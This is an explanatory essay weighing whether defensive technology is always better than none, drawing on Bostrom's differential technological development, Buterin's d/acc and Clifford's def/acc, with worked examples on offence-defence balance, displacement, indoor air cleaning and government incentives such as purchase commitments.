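# Is working on defensive technology always better than not working on it?

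## What the claim says and what it compares

Defensive technology is technology whose main effect is to prevent, detect, limit or repair harm from attacks, accidents or natural hazards. Examples include vaccines, air filters, secure software and systems that detect epidemics early. In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (May 2024), Matt Clifford wrote that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch", whatever one believes about regulation or popular movements. He was inviting founders to build such technology with money from Entrepreneurs First (EF), which invests in individuals before they have a company.

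Other people doubt that defensive work has so few downsides. It can give attackers tools, provoke rival states, encourage the people it protects to take more risks, or lead governments to believe a danger is under control when it is not. The phrase "better than not working on it" has more than one meaning, and how much the two sides disagree depends on which one they use.

### From Bostrom to Buterin

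The idea is much older than the slogan. Anders Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that its first practitioners may have been the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities to withstand sieges.

The claim's modern form dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed what he called differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He argued that bans are weak because a technology with large commercial potential will probably arrive whatever governments forbid, and because with some technologies, such as destructive self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps the order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones,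 "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted an advance that helps offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless it came from a country "we identify as responsible".

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, gave the idea a new name and a political side. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported that week. Buterin presented his own programme, d/acc, alongside "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress of all kinds. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and he credited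 the core idea to earlier writing on differential technology development. He added a concern about control, since a defensive structure such as a castle protects the lord first and strengthens his hold on everyone else. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), contrasts the castles of feudalism with the defence of democratic Switzerland, which he prefers.

Clifford's term, def/acc, is short for defensive acceleration. He quotes Buterin with approval but does not make decentralisation a condition. Clifford says a society facing a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield". Def/acc is the second approach, whereas Bostrom proposed doing both at once. Evidence that the combination reduces risk therefore does not show that strengthening defences would do so by itself.

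The label's meaning has since broadened. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Richard Moulange quotes Clifford as saying that def/acc is "about building the infrastructure for the future where our values win", which could include much that isn't defensive. Moulange's own, narrower version is to first choose the areas that matter most strategically, then look within them for technologies that probably favour defence, and develop some of those faster than the rest.

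### Defensive technology and the offence-defence balance

The seat belt is an everyday example of defensive technology. Sandberg lists it with crumple zones, safety glass and airbags. They don't limit the car's speed, but they make a crash less harmful to the people inside.

*Differential technology development*, a 2022 working paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. It uses a narrower definition, in which a defensive technology reduces the risk from another technology without modifying it. A safety technology, such as a lock that blocks unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, modifies the risky technology. A substitute technology delivers similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. The borders between these categories are soft, since a crumple zone, for example, is part of the car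 it makes safer. The narrow definition also has no obvious place for a flood wall or a vaccine against a natural virus, because the danger does not come from a technology. The broader definition includes both, because it classifies a technology by its main effect.

A technology whose main effect is defensive can also have other effects. Many defensive technologies are dual use, meaning people can use them both to protect and to harm. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that defensive technology is a clear enough category to guide funding.

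The offence-defence balance is the cost of a given attack divided by the cost of defending against it, so a value above one favours the defender. Suppose, with invented prices, that a bicycle lock costs £40 and a thief must spend £120 in tools, time and risk of arrest to defeat it. The balance is 3. If cheap battery-powered cutters then reduce the thief's cost to £20, the balance falls to one half, even though the lock is the same.

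The concept comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined it as the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), extended it to other kinds of attack, including cyberattacks. They stress that there is no single balance for the world, only a balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. (Their own formula turns the fraction upside down, so that a larger number means an easier attack.)

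The balance between attack and defence also changes as budgets grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers only half the border, so the full wall is worth far more than twice as much as the half. A funder who judges a defence by the first part built may therefore underrate it, and one who pays for only half a wall may get very little protection.

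In these terms, Bostrom's "neutral" advance lowers the costs of attack and defence in the same proportion. An advance can lower the cost of defence and still leave defenders worse off. If a research result halves the cost of defending but cuts the cost of attacking to a quarter, the balance drops by half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that work on AI for defence may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in ways that are hard to predict, so policymakers, investors and researchers have to weigh whether a given development improves security overall.

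### Three readings of "always better"

Taken literally, the claim is that every defensive project beats its own absence. Call this the every-project reading. It leaves no room for exceptions.

The presumption reading is milder. It holds that defensive work is good on average, so a funder who knows nothing else about a project should lean towards supporting it, and anyone who objects has to argue against it. Bostrom made a claim of this type in 2002 when he wrote of a "strong prima facie case" for technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks. A prima facie case stands until someone gives a good reason against it. His examples were intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. Many people regard surveillance as a tool of tyranny, so a presumption in its favour may have to outweigh serious objections.

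On the portfolio reading, a society that runs a broad set of defensive projects is better off than one that runs none, even counting the failures and mistakes. Sandbrink and colleagues take a similar approach when they discuss risk-reducing interactions "across technology portfolios". Sandberg also treats technologies as a system whose parts affect one another. He sees an advantage in having many kinds of protective tools rather than searching for one solution, though he says the approach may be no panacea. Clifford's phrase fits the presumption or the portfolio reading better than the literal one because it includes "close to".

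If the claim covers every defensive project, a single counterexample refutes it. Nielsen suggests a possible one, Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for a shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts feared that such a shield would make the United States more willing to strike first, and perhaps provoke the Soviet Union into some rash step.

The other two readings can still be true if one project does net harm. Suppose, for illustration, that nine of ten defensive projects each do 2 units of net good and the tenth does 8 units of net harm. The total is 18 minus 8, or 10, and the average is 1. A funder who backed all ten would do more good than one who backed none, and a project drawn at random would still be a reasonable bet. To refute these readings, a critic has to show that harmful projects are common or that a few are very harmful. If the tenth project did 20 units of harm, the total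 would be minus 2 and both readings would be false.

The same ten projects illustrate the appeal of the selective view, that funders should back defensive projects only after a case-by-case test of whom they help. A perfect test would reject the bad project and raise the total from 10 to 18. But real tests make mistakes, and each good project wrongly rejected lowers the total by 2. If the test rejects the bad project and four of the nine good ones, the total is again 10, and the funder has also paid for the test. People who favor the presumption and people who favor selection can therefore agree about every project and still disagree about policy, because they differ on how well anyone can tell good projects from bad ones beforehand.

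### What "not working on it" means

Whether the claim is true also depends on what "not working on it" means. It may mean doing nothing, so that the money goes unspent and the engineers do work that doesn't affect safety. It may also mean that the same money and engineers go to the most useful alternative. A project can be better than doing nothing but still worse than that alternative.

The two comparisons differ in whether they include opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Comparing defensive work with doing nothing leaves opportunity cost out, because by assumption there was no other useful option. When defensive work is compared with the next best option, opportunity cost determines whether it is the better choice.

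Defensive work can also cause displacement, which happens when people weaken or drop another protective measure because the defensive work exists. Suppose a town buys a second fire engine. If the same money could have paid for sprinklers in the school, the lost sprinklers are an opportunity cost. If the council then cancels its smoke-alarm inspections because the town now has two fire engines, the lost inspections are displacement. The inspections had their own budget and would have gone ahead if the council had not spent the fire-engine money, so their loss counts whether we compare the second engine with sprinklers or with buying nothing. Displacement also matters to Clifford's choice between spear and shield. Someone who thinks regulation matters will see almost no downside to the shield only if building it does not lead governments to regulate less.

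Either comparison must also account for what would have happened anyway. *Differential technological development*, a digest of Bostrom's writings, reproduces his observation in *Superintelligence* (2014) that scientists often call it futile to cut funding for a risky field, arguing that somebody elsewhere will do the research. They almost never call it futile to increase funding, though the argument would seem to apply equally. It also applies to defensive work. If a second laboratory would have finished the same vaccine six months later, the first laboratory has added six months of protection, which may be worth a great deal in a pandemic but is less than the whole value of the vaccine.

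### Adding up the effects

With these distinctions in place, the effect of a defensive project comes down to a short sum:

**Net benefit = protection delivered − help to attackers − harm from the reactions of rivals and of the protected − harm from displacement**

Protection delivered is the harm the project prevents that would otherwise have occurred. Help to attackers comes from dual use, when the project's methods, data or tools also make an attack easier. The term for reactions covers both rivals and the people the defence protects. Rivals may respond with more weapons or an earlier strike. The people it protects may take more risk because they are, or feel, safer, which psychologists and economists call risk compensation. The last term is displacement, as in the smoke-alarm inspections.

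Visible work on a danger can make people believe the danger has shrunk more than it has. The sum has no separate term for this false sense of progress, because the harm comes from people taking more risk or dropping other measures, and the sum already includes both. It does complicate the portfolio reading. Ten visible projects may convince a parliament that the problem is under control, even if any one of them alone would have left it as worried as before. In that case, the portfolio's net benefit is smaller than the total for the ten projects when each is assessed alone.

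In an invented example, a foundation pays for sensors that detect dangerous viruses in the air of a country's airports. The numbers here are illustrative and count lives saved or lost over ten years. The sensors save 100 lives by catching outbreaks early. The published design helps an attacker evade them, with an expected loss of 10 lives. A neighbouring government suspects that the programme hides weapons research, so it expands its own weapons research, which leads to 5 deaths. Some passengers with a cough decide to fly because they trust the sensors to catch anything serious, which leads to 10 deaths. Meanwhile, the health ministry trims the budget of the regional laboratories that look for outbreaks inside the country, which leads to 20 deaths.

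If the ministry instead uses the sensors to justify closing the laboratories altogether, rather than trimming their budget, and everything else stays the same, the loss from displacement is 90.

| Term | Ministry trims the laboratories | Ministry closes the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Protection delivered | +100 | +100 |
| Help to attackers | −10 | −10 |
| Reactions of rivals and of the protected | −15 | −15 |
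| Displacement | −20 | −90 |
| **Net benefit** | **+55** | **−15** |

The sensors are the same in both columns and work equally well. The project breaks even if displacement leads to 75 deaths. Whether it does better or worse depends on a ministry's decision, which even a careful trial of the sensors would not reveal.

The table compares the project with doing nothing. Suppose the foundation could instead have spent the same money on a stockpile of good masks, with a net benefit of 80 lives, calculated the same way. Even in the favourable column, the sensors' net benefit would be 25 lives smaller than that of the masks, though still positive. A supporter who says the sensors are better than nothing and a critic who says the foundation should not have bought them would then both be right.

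## The case that defensive work is close to a free lunch

Clifford believes that almost everything people value depends on scientific and technological progress. Progress also creates dangers, and he thinks the most powerful remedy is often more technology. For example, he writes that Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages if missile defence were better. He also wants better pandemic detection, vaccine development and cyber defence.

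He doesn't expect technology alone to be enough. Before he turned to defensive companies, he advised the British government on the creation of its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. He argues that better defensive technology helps however much or little regulation achieves.

Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people and a defence would save half of them. If the chance of an attack is 10% without regulation, the defence saves 50 lives on average. If good regulation lowers the chance to 2%, the defence saves 10. It saves lives in both cases, so people who disagree about regulation can still agree to build it.

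These figures leave out displacement. If regulators relaxed because of the defence, and the chance rose from 2% back to 4%, the expected number of deaths would be 20 with or without the defence.

### The limits of bans

Bostrom (2002) raised doubts about bans, which are a reason to expect gaps in regulation, at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. He was therefore interested in the order in which technologies arrive. With nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

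The order in which a weapon and the defence against it arrive matters because people are exposed while only the weapon exists. If the weapon will be available in five years and the defence in eight, the gap is three years. With a 10% chance of attack in each of those years, the chance of at least one attack is about 27%. Finishing the defence two years sooner shortens the gap to one year and reduces the chance to 10%, without any government having to enforce a ban.

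History counts against a sweeping version of this argument. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people have given up or restricted asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and that they are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies even when the industries behind them are enormously profitable. But the ozone layer can recover if most producers comply with the ban on CFCs, whereas one release of an engineered virus could start a pandemic.

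Nuclear weapons fall outside Bostrom's argument for a different reason. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen writes that the main obstacle to making a bomb at home is getting fissile material, and the nuclear states still have a fair degree of control over it. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for a technology that is cheap to make, profitable to sell and dangerous even if only one group misuses it. Engineered viruses may soon fit that description, which is one reason so many popular examples of defensive technology come from biology.

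### Defence and free societies

Buterin argues in *My techno-optimism* that easy defence saves lives and wealth, and also helps open and democratic government survive. Switzerland gives its cantons a great deal of power and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. He says the same of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states. He thinks the open Eurasian steppe, where armies could move quickly, had the opposite of good government.

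*d/acc* explains the mechanism most clearly. When attack is easy, people live under a constant threat of catastrophe, and somebody may offer to protect them and then stay in power for good. People have less need of a protector when defence is easy.

Good defences can also reduce the need for coercion. Buterin argues that if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch individual hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

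He wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", because the authorities may be the source of the danger. His example is Covid. He says government-funded research that made viruses more dangerous may have caused the pandemic, and he faults the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of Covid is disputed, but his argument depends only on the weaker premise that authorities sometimes make serious mistakes.

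The same distrust makes Buterin wary of military technology, even when its purpose is defensive. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that somebody might enter the field because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that "something completely different is happening in Gaza". He prefers systems that let people get by when supply chains fail, such as local solar power and food production. He expects that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from disrupted supplies rather than from the blasts and radiation. Local solar power would still help people if missiles got through a shield like Clifford's.

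The historical evidence for the political argument is thin. Switzerland, Zomia and the steppe are a few selected cases, and they show the effects of terrain, not technology. A ruler can move many machines or deny his subjects the use of them, which he can't do with a mountain range. Nielsen objects in his notes on Buterin that technology tends to centralise control among those who make the tools. Even with open-source software, which anyone may modify, only a tiny fraction of people have the skill to do it. So a funder can't assume the political benefit, which depends on who owns and understands a defence.

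### Ordinary disease and ordinary fires

Many defences are useful even if nobody ever attacks. A vaccine factory or a ventilation system works against natural diseases as well as engineered ones, and *My techno-optimism* gives several reasons to expect more natural pandemics. Cities are growing, people fly more, and crowded farms breed new strains of influenza. Buterin later extended the point beyond disease, noting in *d/acc* that solar panels and batteries provide clean energy in normal times and keep a town running when the grid fails.

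Everyday benefits matter to a funder because nobody knows the probability of a deliberate pandemic. If a city spends £10 million a year on cleaner air and saves £12 million in ordinary sick leave and hospital care, the programme pays for itself even with no chance of an attack, and any protection against one is a bonus. A missile interceptor has no everyday benefits, so its whole value depends on an estimate of how likely a missile attack is.

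Fire safety is the largest working example of this kind of defence. Nielsen observes that society dealt with fire by changing the surroundings, with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and institutions that respond to fires, rather than by making matches safe. He puts US spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, or over $900 per resident. His figure comes from an estimate of the total cost of fire, so it may include the cost of damage as well as protection.

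The comparison supports the claim that defence can work across a whole society, since people use fire every day and nobody has to decide in advance who may own a match. It gives less support to the idea that defence is a free lunch. The $300 billion cost is large, and Nielsen adds that many people dislike the fire code. The code is also a regulation that governments compel builders to follow, so in Clifford's terms much of this shield exists because of laws, though those laws regulate buildings rather than matches.

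Society also changed matches themselves, and a safety match normally lights only when struck on the prepared strip. Fire is also easier to defend against than an intelligent attacker, who can look for weaknesses in the defenses. Still, fire safety shows that a rich country will spend a great deal every year to protect everyone from a hazard it can't eliminate.

Nielsen suggests that biology might follow the same pattern. He repeats what he calls a slightly tongue-in-cheek observation from Carl Shulman that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne microbes costs within a small multiple of San Francisco property. Both are very roughly $1,000 a square foot. The comparison suggests that we could afford to make ordinary buildings much safer if biological disasters became bad enough.

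### Cleaning indoor air

Air cleaning is probably the best case for the free-lunch view. When an infected person talks or breathes, they release tiny particles carrying the virus. Some reach a person nearby at once, but many stay in the air and build up in the room. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this build-up is the larger danger with Covid, and that nearly all transmission happens indoors.

There are three main ways to reduce it. Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Filtration traps the particles in a dense mesh, such as a HEPA filter. Ultraviolet light damages the viruses so that they can no longer infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers usually point them at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, and penetrates much less deeply into skin. These lamps can therefore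 shine into the space where people sit, within exposure limits, although they also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs.

All three methods raise the rate at which infectious particles disappear. In a well-mixed room with a constant source, the concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to that rate. Buterin imagines cutting the average time a particle stays in the air from an hour to a minute. The rate then rises from 1 to 60 per hour, so the air contains one-sixtieth as much virus.

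The risk of infection doesn't always fall as steeply. It falls by a smaller proportion for people who would have inhaled far more virus than it takes to infect them. In the usual model, a person who inhales an average of *d* infectious doses is infected with probability 1 − e^(−d). A less ambitious improvement, a sixfold increase in the removal rate, cuts the risk from 26% to 5% for someone who would have inhaled 0.3 doses. For someone who would have inhaled 3 doses, perhaps during a long choir practice, it cuts the risk only from 95% to 39%.

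Defensive measures can stop an epidemic without preventing every infection. If each case infects *R* others on average, measures that cut transmission by a fraction *f* reduce that number to *R*(1 − *f*). The epidemic shrinks when the result is below 1, so *f* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*. When *R* is 2.5, transmission must fall by more than 60%.

In his own example, Buterin imagines an engineered plague with an *R* of 18 that kills 45% of those it infects. He says one can plausibly imagine air cleaning bringing *R* down to 9 or less. The next table applies the same halving to milder diseases.

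| Others infected by each case (*R*) | Cut in transmission that must be exceeded | *R* if air cleaning halves transmission | Further cut that must be exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.75 | None |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 2.5 | 60% |
| 18 | 94% | 9 | 89% |

Halving transmission would end the mildest of these epidemics by itself and leave a manageable task when *R* is 2.5. The plague would still spread very fast, but doctors would have more time to wait for a vaccine. After five rounds of infection, one original case leads to about 1.9 million new cases when *R* is 18 and about 59,000, or 32 times fewer, when it is 9.

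*d/acc* imagines this kind of combination stopping a pandemic in 2042. The disease might have been five times worse than Covid, but filtered air has already slowed its spread. Pocket testers beep when they detect the virus, and 60% of people respond by putting on a mask, and by staying home if they test positive. Together these measures bring *R* below 1, and the outbreak ends in two months.

Both of Buterin's examples are illustrations. He finds the halving from 18 to 9 plausible but did not measure it. His guess is cautious in one way, because he pairs a sixtyfold improvement in a room's air with only a twofold drop in transmission. So large a gap is reasonable, because people also infect one another at close range, before the air has passed through any filter, and many rooms will have no equipment. If air cleaning prevented 80% of infections in the rooms that had it, and 75% of infections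 would otherwise have happened in those rooms, the total would fall by 60%. That is exactly the threshold when *R* is 2.5, so the epidemic would neither grow nor shrink. A programme limited to offices and schools would fall well short if most people caught the disease at home.

To find the real effect, researchers have to count infections as well as particles. Since people in a room share its air, the natural design is to install the equipment in whole buildings chosen at random and compare them with similar buildings without it. But the occupants also breathe untreated air elsewhere. If half their infections come from outside the building, a system that prevents 60% of those inside will cut the total by only 30%. A weak result could therefore mean that the equipment does little, or that it works well but people are often infected elsewhere. Researchers understand how air cleaning removes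 particles much better than they know how many infections it prevents in ordinary buildings, and the case for using it as a defence against pandemics depends on how many it prevents.

### How many defences are like clean air?

Even with that uncertainty, air cleaning has an unusual set of advantages. It is passive, so it protects people who have never heard of it and works before anyone has noticed an outbreak. It is little use to an attacker, because nobody learns how to make a virus by cleaning the air. It is useful without an attack, since it also removes dust, smoke and the germs of ordinary colds. It also doesn't depend on knowing which virus is coming, because a filter catches particles regardless of which virus they carry. Buterin notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that detectors tuned to Covid, by contrast, would find a modified Covid easily but would have much more trouble with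 an arbitrary new plague.

Other defences have some of these features. The following sorting is rough, and a particular product may differ from its class.

| Defence | Works without action on the day | Little use to an attacker | Useful without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air cleaning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire-resistant building materials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local solar power and batteries | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
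| Wastewater monitoring for disease | No, officials must respond | Mostly | Yes |
| Rapid vaccine development | No, people must take the vaccine | Depends on the research | Yes |
| Software that finds security flaws | No, someone must fix them | No | Yes |
| Missile defence | No | Depends on the owner's plans | No |

Only the first two have every advantage without qualification, and both are changes to buildings. Local power comes close, and Buterin says tools for living without long supply chains have a low risk of turning out to be useful for offence. But most of the technologies on Clifford's list are further down the table. Pandemic detection and vaccines need people to respond well, and much cyber defence uses the same knowledge as attack. The free-lunch argument is weaker for these technologies because more can go wrong between the invention and the benefit, but they may still be excellent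 investments. For example, a vaccine that people must choose to take can save far more lives than a filter.

These seven classes of technology show that a funder can accept the case for air filters without accepting the case for defensive technology in general. Seven classes aren't enough to tell what share of all defensive projects resembles clean air.

### What critics said of Buterin's programme

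Buterin told 80,000 Hours that everyone seemed to agree with the basic idea of his programme, and that the criticism he heard mostly concerned money and time. The objection about time is that the programme makes sense if transformative AI is fifty years away but not if it is five years away. He replied that he gives some probability to five years, fifty and even five hundred, so some work should suit each possibility. Long-term projects also help people who want to delay AI explain what the extra time would be for.

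That is a good reason to hold a mixture of projects. It won't persuade someone confident that the danger is five years away, because a two-decade plan to refit buildings would finish too late. In *d/acc*, Buterin called this objection the most compelling criticism he had received, and he responded partly by discussing ways to slow dangerous AI.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that opponents of technology could use d/acc as an excuse to block whatever someone is building now, on the grounds that something safer should come first. Buterin also saw a risk that AI companies could carry on as before and describe their products as defensive. He had seen this happen at Ethereum, where people responded to his essays with perhaps a 10% change in behaviour and a 90% change in how they described it. He argued that every ideology has this problem. That may be true, but the problem still weakens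 the presumption that defensive work is good on average. Once the label brings in money, the average project that carries it may be worse than the average defensive project was before the label existed.

The label is also hard to apply. As Nielsen notes, many countries with nuclear weapons described them as defensive. Asking whether a technology can kill people or save them doesn't settle the question, because a group can kill by withholding a vaccine, and that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had anticipated this difficulty in *My techno-optimism*, where he wrote that people also disagree about exactly what freedom and equality mean, but don't give up those principles because some cases are unclear. His answer is reasonable for setting a general direction, but a funder with a hundred applications needs a more precise test, particularly if many of them are borderline.

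The hardest objection concerns technologies for which no adequate defence exists. Wiblin put to Buterin an argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who expects AI to speed up research in every direction at once. If even one of those directions strongly favours attack, that could be enough for a catastrophe. Buterin answered that a strong defence in one domain can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but he doesn't think it's clear that warfare as a whole favours attack more today than it did a thousand years ago. He accepted that the transition could be dangerous and said he was open to slowing particular sectors if necessary.

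His answer works best for conquest, where a defender who loses a wall can still rely on distance, allies or a better army. It is less convincing for a weapon that could kill most people in a single use. Nielsen calls the extreme cases "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that threaten civilisation and are trivially easy to make once someone knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he considers it a good start that leaves the central problem unsolved, because the only protection may be never to discover them.

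Defence could still lower the total risk in such a world. Buterin's example is cybersecurity, which would remove the whole class of disasters in which an AI breaks into computers. If there were ten separate routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, closing one would reduce the total from nearly 10% to nearly 9%. That reduction is well worth having when the catastrophes would be accidental, but a determined attacker who finds one route closed may take another, leaving the total almost unchanged.

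## The case for defensive founders backed by government incentives

A defence may be hard to sell even if it is worth far more than it costs. A company can sell an alarm to a household that fears burglars, but it can't easily charge people for preventing an epidemic that never reached them. Supporters of defensive start-ups think founders could build much of the missing protection if governments made it profitable.

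### Why markets supply too little protection

Markets supply plenty of safety when customers can see how safe a product is. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen points to aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. A crash quickly costs the companies involved money, and Boeing lost billions over the 737 MAX. He thinks markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with fire and air pollution.

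Protection against epidemics has the same difficulty. It is what economists call a public good, because its benefits spill over to people who don't pay. Suppose a network that detects new diseases costs £20 million a year and is worth £5 a year to each of 10 million people, or £50 million in total. When officials use it to stop an outbreak, they protect subscribers and non-subscribers alike, so most people have no reason to subscribe. If one person in ten pays £5, the company collects only £5 million and closes.

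Demand also tends to come after the disaster. A drug against a rare plague might earn £1 billion during an outbreak, but with a 2% chance of an outbreak each year, that averages £20 million a year. If keeping a factory ready costs £30 million a year, its owner expects to lose money. This holds even if the drug would prevent £20 billion of harm in an outbreak, an average of £400 million a year.

Another problem is that the state is often the only customer for products such as smallpox vaccine or nerve agent detectors. Once a company has spent £200 million developing one, the state can offer a price barely above the cost of manufacture, and the company has no other buyer. Investors can anticipate this, so they may never fund the development, even if officials would have paid a fair price.

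A large company with a working product may also prefer to serve a richer market. According to Moulange, GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

### What founders and governments each contribute

Founders can start quickly. Under the terms Clifford announced in 2024, Entrepreneurs First paid people's living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. It could then invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, plus another $125,000 that would turn into shares on the best terms the company gave a later investor. The founders then spent another 12 weeks preparing to raise more. Someone could therefore go from having no company to seeking serious investment in about six months.

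They also need a customer who finds the product useful. A company runs out of money if nobody wants its tool, while an academic can publish one and move on. Moulange thinks this makes businesses much more likely than academic projects to benefit their intended users.

But customers don't always want the safest product. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. He said he would turn the passenger seats to face backwards, which is very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. The problem is worse for public goods, because the people who benefit aren't the ones who pay. A founder who builds for whoever can pay may end up protecting a few rich firms.

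Governments can change who pays for defensive technology by buying it themselves, holding careless companies liable for the harm they cause, or requiring everyone to meet a standard. They can also let founders talk to users whose work is secret. A start-up can't easily learn what a military laboratory needs if the laboratory's staff may not describe their work, and Moulange notes that some defensive projects have no price signal because they stay inside national security agencies for good reasons. An agency can help by giving a few founders security clearance to see the problem, or by running a prototype on its own data and reporting how well it performed.

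Clifford's programme tried to provide some of these connections. Its advisers included Kate Bingham, former chair of the UK Vaccine Taskforce, and Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that measures to reduce biological risks exist, but the teams to research, prioritise and deploy them do not. If they are right, programmes that create companies address the main shortage. But these programmes will produce more companies with nobody to sell to if the main shortage is buyers.

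### How the incentives work

With a grant, a government agency describes a problem, researchers propose solutions, and reviewers choose which to fund. The agency pays before it sees results, which suits early research that no investor would fund. But the public bears the loss if the research fails, and applicants have to please reviewers rather than users.

Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, an alternative to the review panel in which a sponsor adds to small donations in a way that favours projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total. A project with 100 donors of £1 each would qualify for £10,000, while one with a single £100 donor would qualify for £100. Sponsors scale these sums down to fit their budget. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that the method can become a popularity contest, and that projects working in the background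 may get nothing. This is a serious weakness for defence, because people notice much of it only when it fails.

Unlike a grant, a prize is paid after a team succeeds. The sponsor publishes a goal and a test, and teams compete at their own expense. The sponsor doesn't have to guess which approach will succeed. But if ten equally good teams compete for a single prize of £10 million, each can expect £1 million on average and has little reason to spend more, unless it also hopes to gain customers or a reputation. Sponsors can help smaller teams by paying some of the money at an intermediate stage.

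In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a certain quantity of a product that doesn't exist yet. The contract describes what the product must do. The company develops it at its own risk, an independent body checks that it meets the requirements, and the buyer pays for each unit delivered. If the product fails, the buyer owes nothing.

Ordinary procurement works better when a product exists or nearly does. An agency writes down what it needs, invites bids, chooses a supplier and pays on delivery. Big contractors can wait a year for a decision, but a start-up may run out of cash first. *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by the British technology trade association techUK, describes the design of government contracts as a persistent barrier in itself. Some agencies therefore buy research in stages and can become a company's first customer.

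Liability makes a company pay for harm to others. A water company with weak computer security might face a 1% chance each year of an attack that would do £50 million of damage to its customers. If the customers bear the loss, the company may not bother to improve its security. If the company has to compensate them, it faces an average cost of £500,000 a year, and spending £200,000 to halve the risk would cut that cost by £250,000.

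The incentive is much weaker if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. If the water company is worth only £10 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is £100,000 a year. Halving the risk would then save it only £50,000 a year, so it won't spend £200,000 to do that. Compulsory insurance can restore part of the incentive if insurers can pay.

Buterin suggests making owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking it, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories. He concedes that lawsuits won't restrain militaries, and he worries that too much liability would stop small innovators from taking part.

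Governments sometimes remove liability for people who make defences. In 2005 the US Congress shielded makers and distributors of emergency medical products from most lawsuits, because a company might otherwise refuse to supply a new vaccine to millions of people.

A mandatory standard creates demand by law. Legislators decide what companies must do, regulators check, and companies that don't comply face fines or lose the right to sell. This also helps firms that would have behaved well anyway. If a safety check adds £5 to a £100 product, a company that does it voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a mandate imposes the cost on both. However, the standard may suit only today's technology. Buterin makes this criticism of SB-1047, a proposed Californian AI law that covered models costing over $100 million to train, because developers soon found cheaper ways to make good ones.

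### A purchase commitment in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a vaccine costs £200 million to develop and has a 40% chance of working. Sales would begin five years later, and investors want a return of 8% a year, so £1 of income in five years is worth about 68p to them today.

| | Open market | Guaranteed purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Doses sold if the vaccine works | 20 million | 50 million |
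| Price per dose | £8 | £20 |
| Cost of making each dose | £5 | £5 |
| Income after manufacturing costs | £60 million | £750 million |
| Value today, allowing for failure and delay | £16 million | £204 million |
| Cost of development | £200 million | £200 million |
| **Expected profit** | **−£184 million** | **+£4 million** |

The guarantee is just enough to make an otherwise hopeless investment worthwhile. The government pays £1 billion for 50 million doses if the vaccine works and nothing if it fails.

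The government has to get the price about right, but the official who sets it rarely knows the vaccine's odds of working as well as the company does. At £19 a dose, the company would expect to lose about £9 million and would probably stay away. But if the company knows that the vaccine has a 60% chance of working, £20 a dose gives it an expected profit of £106 million, far more than it needed.

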